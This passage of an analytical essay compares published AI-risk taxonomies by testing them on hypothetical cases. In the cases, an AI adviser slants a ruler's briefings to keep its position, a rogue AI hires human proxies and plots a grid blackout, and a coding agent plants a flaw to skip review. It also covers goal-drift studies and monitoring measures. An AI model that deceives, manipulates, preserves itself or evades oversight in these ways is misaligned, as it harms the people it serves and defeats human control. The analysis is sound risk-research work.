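Their analysis of Type 3 does cover systems with something more like a plan. A system that learns from a user's approval might trick him into thinking it is more helpful than it is. It might also create new problems for him so that he relies on it more, which they call racketeering, and it has an incentive to stop him from turning it off. This describes the ruler's adviser well, since it exaggerates threats and works to keep its place in the office. But Critch and Russell don't give such behaviour its own type, and treat it as one way a well-intentioned product can go wrong.

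They suggest that "assistance games" could help. In an assistance game, the system's objective is to serve a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what the person does. Deceiving the person would make that evidence less reliable. Critch and Russell point out that the technology might still change the person's preferences. After six years of alarming briefings, the ruler may sincerely want the journalists in prison, and an adviser that served him faithfully would help keep them there.

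### The human proxies and the word "creators"

The case of the human proxies is easier to classify. It is Type 3 if the developer expected the misaligned system to do good, and Type 4 if the developer released the system despite tests showing it trying to copy itself onto outside computers.

The tree covers only the people who created the system, so helpers don't affect where an outcome is placed. The worker who plugs in the cables, the figurehead who chairs the electricity board and the engineer who wants a blackout are all left out because none of them created it. The engineer's malice therefore has no effect on the placement, even though a court would probably hold him responsible before anyone else. That is an odd result for a taxonomy of accountability. Elsewhere in the paper, Critch and Russell ask more broadly whose actions led to the risk, and the engineer would count under that wording.

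The paper is inconsistent about who counts as a creator. The tree describes Type 5 as AI that criminals create to inflict harm, but the passage on Type 5 is about people who repurpose a system that someone else made. Its examples are delivery-drone software adapted for carrying explosives and a therapy program altered to cause trauma. Type 6 covers AI that states deploy, whoever built it. In the hiring story, one group of scientists made the algorithm, so the answer to the first question should be "yes". Critch and Russell still put the story under Type 1, apparently because so many different people used the algorithm.

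This matters most for the version of the steered ruler case in which he wants his opponents in prison. Suppose he bought an ordinary commercial assistant and used it to put them there. If "creators" means only the people who built the system, the case is Type 3 or Type 4, depending on what the company expected. If it also includes people who repurpose a system, the case is Type 6. Similarly, the human proxies case might be Type 5 if an engineer rewrites the AI system's code so that it can control the grid, but not if the engineer only lets a stranger into the substation.

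The broader meaning is closer to how people usually assign blame. But it can give a system two sets of creators with different intentions, and the tree has no rule for choosing between them. Classifying all such cases as Type 1 wouldn't help, because an attack by a terrorist who arms a delivery drone would then also be Type 1, with responsibility shared between him and the drone company.

An AI system could count as a creator. If the misaligned system writes the program that shuts down the grid, it is the program's creator, it intends harm and it isn't a state, so the answers lead to Type 5, criminal weaponization, perhaps without any human criminal. Critch and Russell don't suggest this reading, and their examples of creators are all human groups: a company, a military and a social movement.

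### The Production Web

In "The Production Web", the paper's second story for Type 1, many people are in the steered ruler's position. Competing companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that keep human workers can't match the prices of firms that don't, so almost all of them automate or close. Automated companies in construction, freight and related industries begin trading mostly with one another, until together they can run without anything from outside.

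The human board members can't tell whether these companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for basic needs, and farmland and drinking water are running out. In the best ending, people shut the companies down but then face decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine.

Critch had published several versions of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one version the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. Both end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives events. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever people or systems carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still gets there if one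 person wanders off or someone new takes the lead.

On this view, fixing or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough. But Critch doesn't reject explanations that focus on individual agents. He thinks it is valuable both to make sure that every system strongly prefers not to push people aside and to reduce the competition.

It is debatable how much of the harm comes from competition. The companies' software learned its goals by imitating human business leaders, and those goals are a vague mix of profit, size, market share and status, so each system may be misaligned on its own. An automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would presumably warn them that the water was running out. But a board might have told it to stop checking in because meetings slowed the company relative to its rivals. In that case, the board would have lost control even though the software was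 following its instructions.

A board member in this story and a ruler with a single vendor's adviser are both formally in charge of something they no longer direct. Their cases fall under different types because many companies built the software in the Production Web and only one built the adviser. As a remedy for Type 3, Critch and Russell mostly discuss how to design systems that benefit the people who use them. For Type 1, they want institutions that can monitor how computing systems interact worldwide and check whether people could still shut them down or redirect them.

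### Accountability and an AI system's own aims

Sorting by who built the system is useful to regulators, who can fine a company or order an audit of it but can't fine an AI adviser whose behavior drifts. The types also separate honest mistakes from dangers that the creators knew about and accepted, which answers much of Krueger's complaint that calling something an "accident" excuses developers who should have known better.

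The decision tree depends on what the creators expected, not on what they should have expected. If a company tests its product carefully, finds signs of drift and continues anyway, it moves from Type 3 to Type 4, while a company that avoids testing can stay in Type 3. Outsiders may also struggle to prove what a company knew. To help with both problems, Critch and Russell propose that companies keep records of how their products affect users. They also want AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, so that indifferent developers find it harder to ignore what those systems do.

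The bigger problem is that a case's type doesn't show whether the system is working against its users, which could lead someone to the wrong remedy. An official who classed the ruler's adviser as Type 6 would find remedies mainly for war between states, such as AI tools for negotiating peace treaties and ways for countries to share control of powerful systems. These would not help the official discover that the adviser had aims of its own. An AI system that mediates between governments is also what goes wrong in "The Corrupt Mediator".

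Critch later co-wrote a taxonomy that includes an AI system's own aims. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans, first by whether anyone intended to kill. They then divide the intentional cases by who held that intent: states, institutions, individuals or AI itself.

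Two of the stories in this taxonomy resemble the test scenarios. In the one about unintentional killing, politicians all but promise to rubber-stamp the advice of their AI systems, and machines gradually crowd people out of politics and the economy until most of them starve. In the story about AI intent, a social taboo keeps the most capable AI systems from acting freely in public, so they work through employees who follow their instructions. Another AI system, on a social media platform, sends a robot with a bag of cash to bribe an employee of an AI company into stealing the source code of a more capable system. The bribed employee resembles the human proxies, and Critch and Tsimerman class the story by the AI system's intent rather than his.

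Some cases fit more than one of these categories, since a person and an AI system may share an aim. To make the categories exclusive, Critch and Tsimerman suggest using the first one that fits, in this order: unintentional killing, then killing by states, institutions, individuals and AI. Because AI comes last, a case counts as killing by AI only if no human shared the intent. Suppose the AI system in the human proxies scenario intended its blackout to kill everyone and succeeded. If it used paid workers who knew nothing of the plan, the case would count as killing by AI. It would count as killing by an individual if an engineer who shared the aim carried out the plan, even if the AI system had devised all of it and recruited him.

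## Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside: four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, divides catastrophic risk by its sources, and a single catastrophe can have several. It has no rule like Critch and Tsimerman's order of precedence, which gives each catastrophe one category even when a person and an AI system both intended it.

| Source | Kind of cause | What it covers |
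|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Bioterrorism, propaganda, mass surveillance, people who set dangerous AI agents loose |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies and companies that deploy unsafe systems, or hand decisions to AI, to keep up with rivals |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Leaks, bugs and poor safety decisions inside the organisations that develop and deploy AI |
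| Rogue AIs | Internal | Systems that pursue goals against people's interests |

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cite Yampolskiy for the four kinds of cause, but they changed the environmental one a good deal. His included cosmic rays, and theirs is competition between countries or companies. They also include a category for systems that become dangerous independently, which Critch and Russell's tree lacks. Goal drift has its own section there, whereas Shah and colleagues leave it for future work.

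### Sources and outcomes

A source is where a danger comes from, as distinct from the outcome it leads to. The same outcome, human extinction, could begin with terrorists who use AI to design a virus or with automated armies that retaliate against a false alarm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside separate these two sources because they need different interventions. They call their four groups the "main sources" of catastrophic risk, but don't claim that the list is complete or that a risk can have only one source.

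Their conclusion also calls the four sources "proximate causes", a less suitable term. A proximate cause is normally the one nearest to the harm, but an AI race is usually further from it, since somebody still has to release the unsafe system.

Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a 2025 textbook, explains what a risk source is in terms of safety engineering. A hazard, or risk source, is something that could cause harm, such as a flammable liquid. It doesn't pose a risk automatically: a shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk if nobody goes in the water. The book's basic equation multiplies the probability of an accident by its severity, and then adds up the results for every hazard:

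Risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

This sum can count mixed cases twice. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a dictatorship that requires both a malicious ruler and an AI system whose goals drift. An analyst who enters the full 2% under both malicious use and rogue AIs will get 4%. A more detailed version of the equation in the same book adds up independent hazards, but these two are not independent. The four sources therefore work better as a list of places to intervene than as a way to divide up the total risk.

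### The steered ruler in two chapters

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside don't discuss a ruler whose adviser drifts, but two of their chapters each describe part of his story.

The chapter on malicious use distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by people in power. Later work on AI-enabled coups develops the concern about top-down misuse. This kind of misuse can start as a precaution. A government that fears terrorists with AI might expand surveillance and keep powerful systems in the hands of a trusted minority, who could then use them to suppress dissent. With AI, such a regime would no longer need to enlist millions of citizens as functionaries. It might also last longer. Dictatorships are vulnerable when the dictator dies, but AI systems are hard to "kill" and could keep the leadership going.

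The first two years of the darker version fit this description, but the busy ruler doesn't, because malicious use requires an intention to cause harm.

The remark about a dictator's death is more informative about mixed cases. If an AI system keeps a regime in place from one dictator to the next, it is no longer obvious that a person is misusing the system. The paper still discusses this case under malicious use, presumably because the system would still serve the aims of whoever set it up. If the system's goals had drifted by then, the same regime would belong in the chapter on rogue AIs.

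That chapter covers the later years of every version. An adviser with a plan combines goal drift with deception and power-seeking, which the chapter also covers. An adviser whose slant is only a habit is closer to what the chapter calls proxy gaming, where a system does well on a measurable stand-in for what people want. OpenAI once trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. The ruler's ratings work like those points, because the ruler rated alarming briefings higher than accurate ones.

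This version falls somewhere between misalignment and an accident under Grey and Segerie's definitions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside count it as rogue AI whether or not the system has a plan.

The other two chapters can apply as well. The AI race is a source if the ruler delegated so much because rival governments were doing the same, and organizational risk is a source if the developer shipped updates without checking for drift. The busy version can then involve three of the four sources, and the darker version can involve all four.

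### How a means becomes an end

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe their section on goal drift as their most speculative. Its main mechanism is intrinsification, in which an agent comes to want for its own sake something it first wanted only as a means. Their example is money, which people want at first for what it buys. Because having money so often coincides with getting something they want, the brain comes to associate the two. Eventually money alone can trigger the brain's reward response, and some people keep accumulating it with nothing in mind to buy.

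Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. If a certain condition is present almost every time the system succeeds, the system may start to seek that condition even when it no longer helps. Power is a likely candidate because more of it helps with so many tasks. Staying switched on is another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, Critch's co-author on TASRA, points out that even a machine built only to fetch coffee can't do so if it no longer exists.

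The ruler's adviser could drift in this way. At first, it can write good briefings only if it stays in use, and it writes better ones when it has access to more of the ministries' work. Its ratings rise each time its role expands. After enough updates, keeping its place and taking on more work could become its goals, and writing briefings could become a means to them. By the sixth year, the system behaves as if this has happened.

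This kind of drift requires a system that can keep changing after its initial training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expect most systems to do so, because people will want them to improve and take in new information. Developers will also replace them with new systems that have different designs and training data. The ruler's adviser meets the condition because it receives regular updates.

A group's goals can drift too. The paper's human examples include the Red Scare of 1947 to 1957, when fear of communism led to blacklists and widespread surveillance in the United States. Among AI agents, this might happen because they copy one another or because competition favours agents with certain goals. Suppose the ruler had a team of specialised assistants, and his office kept those he praised and dropped the rest. The team's aims could shift even if no assistant's aims had changed, so an engineer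 who compared each assistant with its original design would find nothing wrong.

*Technical Report* (2025) later evaluated agents built on language models for goal drift. It uses a simulated environment in which different goals require incompatible actions, so the agent's choices show which goal it is following. Some tests check for something close to intrinsification, by seeing whether an agent returns to its original goal after pursuing another one as a means. All the agents tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they came under pressure to abandon the goal.

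Newer agents drift less from their goals. For *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a trading simulation. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift instead of correcting it. The ruler's office might have the same problem if it bought a better adviser and had it read six years of the old adviser's briefings.

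These experiments study drift within a long task, whereas the ruler's adviser drifts through updates to the model itself. The experiments are good evidence that agents can drift from a goal, but weaker evidence for intrinsification during training. *Inherited Goal Drift* also raises the concern that progress against drift could remove a safeguard, because an agent that can't keep to a goal for long can't carry out a long deception either. The AI system in the human proxies scenario needs to keep to its goal long enough to hire people, move its copies and prepare a blackout.

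### Helpers of a rogue system and builders of one

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* places at least some cases of AIs using human proxies under rogue AIs. Its chapter on rogue AIs opens with ways such systems could gain power. They could hire people to do physical work and to guard their hardware with weapons. They could also ally with factions, organisations or states and play them off against one another, as the conquistadors did. A system might offer a country advanced weapons technology in return for protection, and build in a hidden way to control the weapons.

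The paid workers clearly fit the remark about hiring. The engineer who wants a blackout resembles the allies, but counting him or the figurehead among them is an inference, because the passage is about groups and states. In all three variants, the rogue system is a source of the risk, whatever its helpers know. The engineer intends harm, so malicious use could be a second source in his case.

Two chapters of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside cover the reverse situation, in which a person deliberately builds a dangerous system. Their example under malicious use is ChaosGPT. A month after GPT-4's release, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent instructed to "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but could do little more.

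Under rogue AIs, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's speculation that a ruler like Vladimir Putin might give AI agents ambitious goals. Such a ruler might also supervise them very little, since restrictions would make them less effective. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside consider these ideal conditions for a system to start seeking power.

Whoever set up ChaosGPT was trying to make a rogue AI, while Hinton's ruler wants a system that serves him and may end up with a rival. Hinton's example is the closest the paper comes to the darker version of the steered ruler, and its placement suggests that a system's power-seeking belongs under rogue AIs even if its owner is malicious. The match isn't exact, because the system in Hinton's example seeks power to reach the goals its owner set, whereas the steered ruler's adviser has come to pursue its own goals.

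### Two accounts of ceding control

Gradual loss of control also appears in two places. The chapter on the AI race covers enfeeblement, in which people hand over tasks, out of rivalry or convenience, until they depend on AI completely. Grey and Segerie class this as a systemic risk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say that humanity would then no longer be in effective control, and this could happen even if every AI system did its job well.

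The chapter on rogue AIs starts with a similar handover. People cede control to groups of AI systems, which start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. By then, people may be unable to take the work back.

The busy ruler's case fits both chapters in turn. By the third year he depends on the system, as the race chapter describes, and by the sixth the system has its own goals. The difference is inside the system, where his staff can't easily see it, so someone who saw only the signed orders couldn't tell which chapter applied.

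The race chapter also covers evolutionary pressures, which blurs the boundary further. Developers copy the systems that people like and find useful, and drop the others. A system that charms its users, or makes an office too complicated to run without it, is therefore more likely to spread. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call such traits "selfish" even when the system has no malicious intent and may have no concept of a human. The slanted briefings could arise this way if the developer kept whichever version earned the best ratings. They would then be a product of selection, which belongs under the AI race, as well as a case of proxy gaming.

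### Chains of causes and shared control

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give a few examples of how their four sources affect one another. In one, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person obtains it. In another, competition and weak safety practices lead a research team to mistake progress in general capabilities for progress in safety. More capable models then arrive sooner, which increases competition and leaves less time to learn how to control them, until people lose control of one. In a third, an arms race makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so any loss of control is deadlier.

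A chain like these describes the history of the steered ruler well. Rivalry or malice leads him to adopt the system, his dependence on it lets the drift go unnoticed, and the drifting system comes to shape his decisions. But the chain fits the sixth year badly, because the ruler is still doing his part. Every order still needs both the system's draft and his signature, whereas the careless company in the leak example has finished its part by the time the criminal uses the stolen system.

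The difference affects the remedy. Better security at the company could have prevented the criminal's attack. In the darker version, someone would have to deal with both the drift and the ruler. If an engineer repaired only the drift, the ruler would regain a reliable tool for jailing his opponents. Removing only the ruler would leave his successor with the slanted briefings.

None of the examples involves a malicious person and a misaligned system working together, although the paper says that sources can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". The word "combine" could include shared control, but it doesn't specify how that would work.

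Hendrycks provides a better tool for this in the textbook's more detailed risk equation:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h is a hazardous event. On a slippery floor, exposure depends on how many people walk across it and how long it stays wet, and vulnerability depends on factors such as their bone strength. Because the terms multiply, none has to come first, and reducing any one reduces the risk. For the busy ruler, the hazard is the adviser's drift, the exposure is how much government work passes through it, and the vulnerability is his failure to compare its briefings with the ministries' reports.

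The equation is less suited to the version in which the ruler is himself a danger. The textbook calls a hazard with malicious intent a threat, and the ruler would need his own entry in the sum, so one dictatorship would again be counted twice.

Hendrycks also has doubts about simple causal models in general. The textbook lists fault trees, the method behind Critch and Russell's taxonomy, among techniques that can be useful but are insufficient for complex systems of people and technology.

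### From four sources to three threats

The textbook keeps the four sources, their causes and the chains almost word for word. It also loosely matches each source to a later chapter, for example malicious use to governance and rogue AIs to the safety of single systems. Hendrycks calls this match imperfect because many of the risks cut across it. The chapter on single systems, for instance, has one heading on people who enlist AI to seek power and another on structural pressures toward power-seeking AI.

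Hendrycks divides the risks differently in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper names three threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that nobody controls. It sorts these threats by who or what endangers a state, rather than by the kind of cause.

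Three of the older causes reappear under the third threat, loss of control. It can happen structurally, as society hands over decisions to AI, intentionally, when someone releases a dangerous system, or accidentally, when AI systems that design their own successors advance faster than the safeguards. The list omits internal causes, which included goal drift in 2023, though the strategy mentions elsewhere that AI systems acquire values that nobody programmed into them.

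The busy ruler closely fits the structural route. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loss of control through many small decisions, each of which seems sensible because it saves time or money. They also warn that human oversight of military AI could shrink to reflexively clicking "accept". The human proxies fit the third threat in a general way, although the strategy's main story about an escaped system starts with a person releasing it, and the system then uses hacked robots as its "proxies".

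The darker version fits less well than it did in 2023. An entrenched dictatorship now appears under competition between states, as something a country might establish once it monopolizes the most powerful AI. A ruler who jails his own citizens without threatening another country has no obvious place in the classification.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's very powerful AI endangers a state whether the rival controls it or loses control of it, and that the state may threaten sabotage in both cases. Foreign governments alarmed by a ruler's AI may therefore have little reason to ask whether he or the AI is in charge. The ruler's own citizens do need to know, because they have to decide whether to replace him, the system or both.

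Another part of the strategy, on legal duties for AI agents, is more useful to them, although Hendrycks and colleagues don't present it as a way to classify risks. They propose that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, keep that person reasonably informed without important omissions, and take reasonable care not to harm the public. During the first two years of the darker version, the adviser fails only in its duty to the public, because it serves the ruler faithfully. Once it slants his briefings to protect its own position, it also fails in its duty to him. A court could find both failures in the same security order without deciding whether the ruler or the adviser was in control.

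## Google DeepMind: four areas that are allowed to overlap

In a scheme that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, Shah and colleagues divide AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They expect many real cases to fall into more than one area, and they advise developers to use the remedies for each area that applies.

The areas group risks that share remedies, so the same outcome can fall under more than one area. Loss of human control, for example, can fall under three. If someone deliberately sets a dangerous system loose, it is misuse, because the defences would resemble those against terrorists who want AI's help with a weapon. If the system escapes control without anyone wanting it to, it is misalignment. If people hand over so much to AI that they gradually stop being in charge, it is a structural risk.

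| Area | What drives the risk | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | A user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent |
| Misalignment | The AI is an adversary | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent |
| Mistakes | The world is complex | A short series of outputs causes harm that the system did not foresee and the developer did not intend |
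| Structural risks | Incentives and culture | Many actors interact, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented the harm |

Shah and colleagues plan remedies only for misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to keep severe mistakes rare. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't supply by itself.

The plan also covers only significant harm to humanity, and jailing journalists in one country might not qualify. But Shah and colleagues say the four areas apply to harm from AI in general, so it is fair to apply them to the two scenarios.

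### What it means for an AI system to know

The test for misalignment depends on whether a system causes harm "knowingly", a word Shah and colleagues use in an unusually broad sense. In their fuller definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for an *intrinsic reason* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a simple tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system can't put it into words.

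An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. Suppose an AI assistant makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody told the assistant. The harm depends on information the system could not have had, so it counts as a mistake.

Some of the paper's examples of misalignment are mundane. A lending system counts as misaligned if some part of it marks applicants down for belonging to a minority group. So does an assistant that praises an argument because the user said he liked it. In one experiment, a model's opinion of an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. A trading system could also become misaligned if its training rewards profitable fraud and penalises only the fraud that someone catches. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, but it would still be misaligned.

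The harm in the steered ruler case is misalignment whether or not the adviser has a plan, which the word "knowingly" seemed to leave open. An adviser whose slant is only a habit is in much the same position as the flattering assistant, because training on the ruler's ratings made the slant part of the model. This placement is inferred, but the flattery example makes it fairly safe.

GPT-2 learned to be offensive after someone reversed a sign in its scoring code. Grey and Segerie call this an accident, but by Shah and colleagues' test the resulting model is misaligned, because the reversed sign is an incorrect input to training.

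Misalignment is defined broadly enough to include an adviser that slants its briefings out of habit, which doesn't fit the paper's own description of misalignment as driven by an "adversary" in any ordinary sense. The broad definition is useful in practice because when the cause of a harm lies inside the model, an engineer can look for it there without examining how the ruler uses the system. For the other three areas, someone has to examine how and where people use it.

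### The adviser and the city planners

Of the scenarios that Shah and colleagues classify, "Paternalism" is the closest to the steered ruler. In it, an AI system helping to plan a new city chooses one layout for every neighbourhood. It persuades the city planners to adopt the plan, fabricates polls that show popular support and hides the complaints it receives. It knows that most people would dislike the result, but believes they would agree if they knew better. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment and suggest that training may occasionally have rewarded the system for changing people's minds.

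Like the ruler, the planners have the formal authority, and they approve a plan based on information that the system has doctored. Their part in the outcome doesn't affect how it is classified.

The ruler's adviser wants to keep its place in the office, which is a less high-minded motive. The difference shouldn't matter, because the test is only whether the designers would endorse the reason for the harm. A company that set out to build an honest adviser would endorse neither motive, so the case of the busy ruler is misalignment if such a company built the system.

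The version with a plan also fits what Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns them most. Their example is a coding system whose training rewards it for each software change that passes review. It learns to want its changes accepted, which is not quite the same as wanting to write good code. Once the developers trust it, they give it more permissions and check its work less. It then uses the permissions to install a flaw that lets it skip review. The adviser gains power in a similar way, but through the ruler's signature rather than the programmers' approval.

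The scenario involves goal drift, but that doesn't necessarily put it outside the plan. Shah and colleagues leave a particular kind of drift for future work, in which a model might reason so powerfully while in use that its concepts change, and its goals change with them. This could undo what its training achieved. In early 2025, they thought models were too weak at this kind of learning for the risk to be pressing. They pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of the relevant skill. Leading models now do well on much harder versions of those puzzles, so the case for waiting is weaker.

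The ruler's adviser instead changes through its updates, which the plan does cover. If the ratings reward alarm instead of accuracy, the adviser is exploiting a flaw in what its designers asked for, which Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. Alternatively, the adviser may have had approval as its goal all along, and nobody noticed until it began proposing judges and police chiefs. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an unintended goal that looks fine in training and only shows in new situations. Only an adviser that reasoned its way to new goals between updates would clearly be left for later.

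### Two definitions of structural risk

If the adviser had never drifted and had served the office faithfully, there would be no misalignment, and the case would look structural. Shah and colleagues list, as an example of structural risk, AI systems that take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control, and they cite "Gradual Disempowerment".

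The paper defines structural risk in two ways. In its summary, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The later section on structural risks instead considers whether any human or AI system intended the harm, and whether its causes built up over a long enough period that people had, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

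The two definitions often lead to the same classification, but they can lead to different ones when one person is careless or self-interested over a long period. Suppose the adviser is sound, but the chief of police gives it inflated threat figures to get a bigger budget. He doesn't want anyone in prison. A single alarming briefing based on his figures is a mistake, because nobody told the system they were false. Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to a series of outputs short enough that the social setting stays roughly constant, so six years of such briefings don't qualify.

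Under the later definition, the harm done over those six years is a structural risk, because nobody intended it and there was ample time to notice it. It is not a structural risk under the summary's definition, because one honest police chief would have prevented it all. It then fits none of the four areas. A government that accepts the later definition might therefore look for new institutions when it could start by replacing the police chief.

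The faithful adviser case raises the same problem. If the ruler delegated out of laziness, the summary's test excludes the case, because a more diligent ruler would have kept control. If rival governments were moving so fast that any successor would have delegated as much, the case passes the test. Both versions are structural under the later definition.

The later definition can add a second label to the case of the busy ruler with a slanted adviser. When the slant is only a habit, arguably nobody intended the result, and it took six years to develop, so the case is structural as well as misalignment. By the summary's test, it is only misalignment, because realigning a single system would have prevented the harm. The extra label does little damage, since the areas may overlap and the plan still covers misalignment. It could still mislead a developer who took "structural" to mean that someone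 else should solve the problem.

Not all of the later section's examples fit its definition. In one, AI enables unprecedented surveillance and makes it easier for a dictatorship to lock itself in, but somebody usually intends a dictatorship. This example fits the summary's test better, at least when the AI would keep the regime going after the dictator had gone. Shah and colleagues introduce the examples as problems that people have raised under this heading, so they may not have meant each one to meet the definition exactly. Perhaps the unintended part is that AI makes all such regimes more durable.

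The later section's list suggests that the darker version of the steered ruler case is a structural risk, but the section's definition rules this out because the ruler meant to imprison his opponents.

### A mixed case and its remedies

Shah and colleagues say the four areas are "not a categorization", because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Their example of an overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its weights, which they count as a combination of misuse and misalignment.

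Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, read strictly, doesn't cover this case, because the AI system uses the person. Grey and Segerie's definitions classify it as misalignment alone for much the same reason. But Shah and colleagues seem to count any case in which a malicious person takes part as misuse, whoever had the idea. That makes sense given their purpose, because the safeguards that block a malicious person also block one whom an AI system recruited.

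The case of the engineer who wants a blackout is close enough to this example to count as both misuse and misalignment. The paid workers neither want harm nor know of any, so their version of the human proxies case is only misalignment. The figurehead's case depends on what he wants. It involves no misuse if he enjoys chairing the electricity board and doesn't know that a blackout is coming.

Shah and colleagues recommend using the remedies from each area for such combinations, though they would like future work to look for remedies specific to combinations. The advice works well for the stolen weights. The developer can guard against the thief by limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own. It can also treat the model as an untrusted employee, restricting its permissions, logging what it does and looking for unusual behaviour. These measures help one another because monitoring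 makes it harder for the model to recruit anyone, and a recruit without access is of little use to it.

It also works, at least in theory, when a private company sells the adviser to the malicious ruler. The company could train the model to refuse requests for repression, watch for attempts to get round the refusals and close his account. It could also audit the model for drift. One remedy for misuse is to restrict a powerful model to users the developer has vetted, but in practice a head of government would probably be among the first approved unless the company looked closely at how he governs.

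If the ruler controls the developer, because his security ministry built the adviser or because he has taken over the company, he could order the developer to drop most of the remedies for misuse. He could have the refusals trained out, switch off the monitoring and put himself on the list of approved users. He would keep only the remedies for misalignment, since he wants a system that obeys him.

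Even that half may work badly in his office. One main proposal is amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judge decides between them. If the ruler is the judge, he will be deciding after six years of alarming briefings. Shah and colleagues recognise that people may have systematic biases even about fairly simple questions, and suggest that developers might model and correct for them, but a ruler who doesn't know he has been steered is unlikely to ask for that correction.

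Another proposal is that a system check with its user before taking any important or irreversible action. The adviser already does this, because the ruler signs every order. The ruler needs a judge who has not been reading the briefings, such as a court or an outside auditor. The paper's proposals would help such an auditor, but the ruler would have to allow one.

### Harm that the developer wants

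Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended, which causes a problem when a ruler controls the developer. If the ministry that built the adviser wants its critics in prison, using the adviser to put them there is not misuse, and an adviser that does as it is told is not misaligned. The arrests are not mistakes, because the ministry intended them, and they aren't structural, because a person wanted them and could have decided otherwise.

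The first two years of the darker version therefore fit none of the four areas if the ministry built the adviser. If a private company built it and objects to this use, the same arrests are misuse. Critch and Russell's tree classifies the ministry's system more clearly, because it has a type for AI that states build to do harm.

In the sixth year, an order might name two people for arrest. One is a journalist whom the ministry would have arrested anyway. The other is a loyal official whom the adviser described as a traitor after he asked why so much work was going through it. The official's arrest is misalignment, because the ministry never wanted a system that removes its own critics from the government. The journalist's arrest still fits none of the four areas. To classify each arrest, an investigator would have to know what the ministry wanted for that person.

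The gap extends to any harmful system that works as its developer intended, including one that the developer has secretly trained to be loyal to one person. If a single employee planted that loyalty without the company's knowledge, the harm would go against the company's intent, and misuse would fit again. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to misuse assumes dangerous abilities appear in models from a central developer. This limit matters for the version with a dozen contractors, because it would be hard to block access to an ability that came from combining several parts, each easy to copy.

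None of this contradicts the paper, which does not claim to be exhaustive. It is a developer's plan for its own systems, so it naturally treats the developer as the party that applies the safeguards. Shah and colleagues also leave out governance, though they describe it as at least as important as the technical work. But as a general classification of AI risk, the four areas have no place for a government that builds its own tools of repression.

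### Manipulation and misalignment in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind applies part of this approach through its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its most powerful models. The rules centre on critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm if it had no added safeguards. The company tests for these levels and decides what safeguards a model needs before release. Version 3.0 of the framework dates from September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and version 3.1 from April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

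Both versions place harmful manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the manipulation level when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that severe harm could reasonably follow. The company calls this level exploratory because research on it is at an early stage.

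That description fits the ruler's adviser well, and it doesn't specify who wants the manipulation. But it appears under the heading of misuse, which in this framework means that "threat actors" exploit a model's abilities, whether the model is on the market or stolen. The AI planner in the Paternalism scenario manipulates people on its own initiative, so it would have the ability that the level describes without posing a misuse risk.

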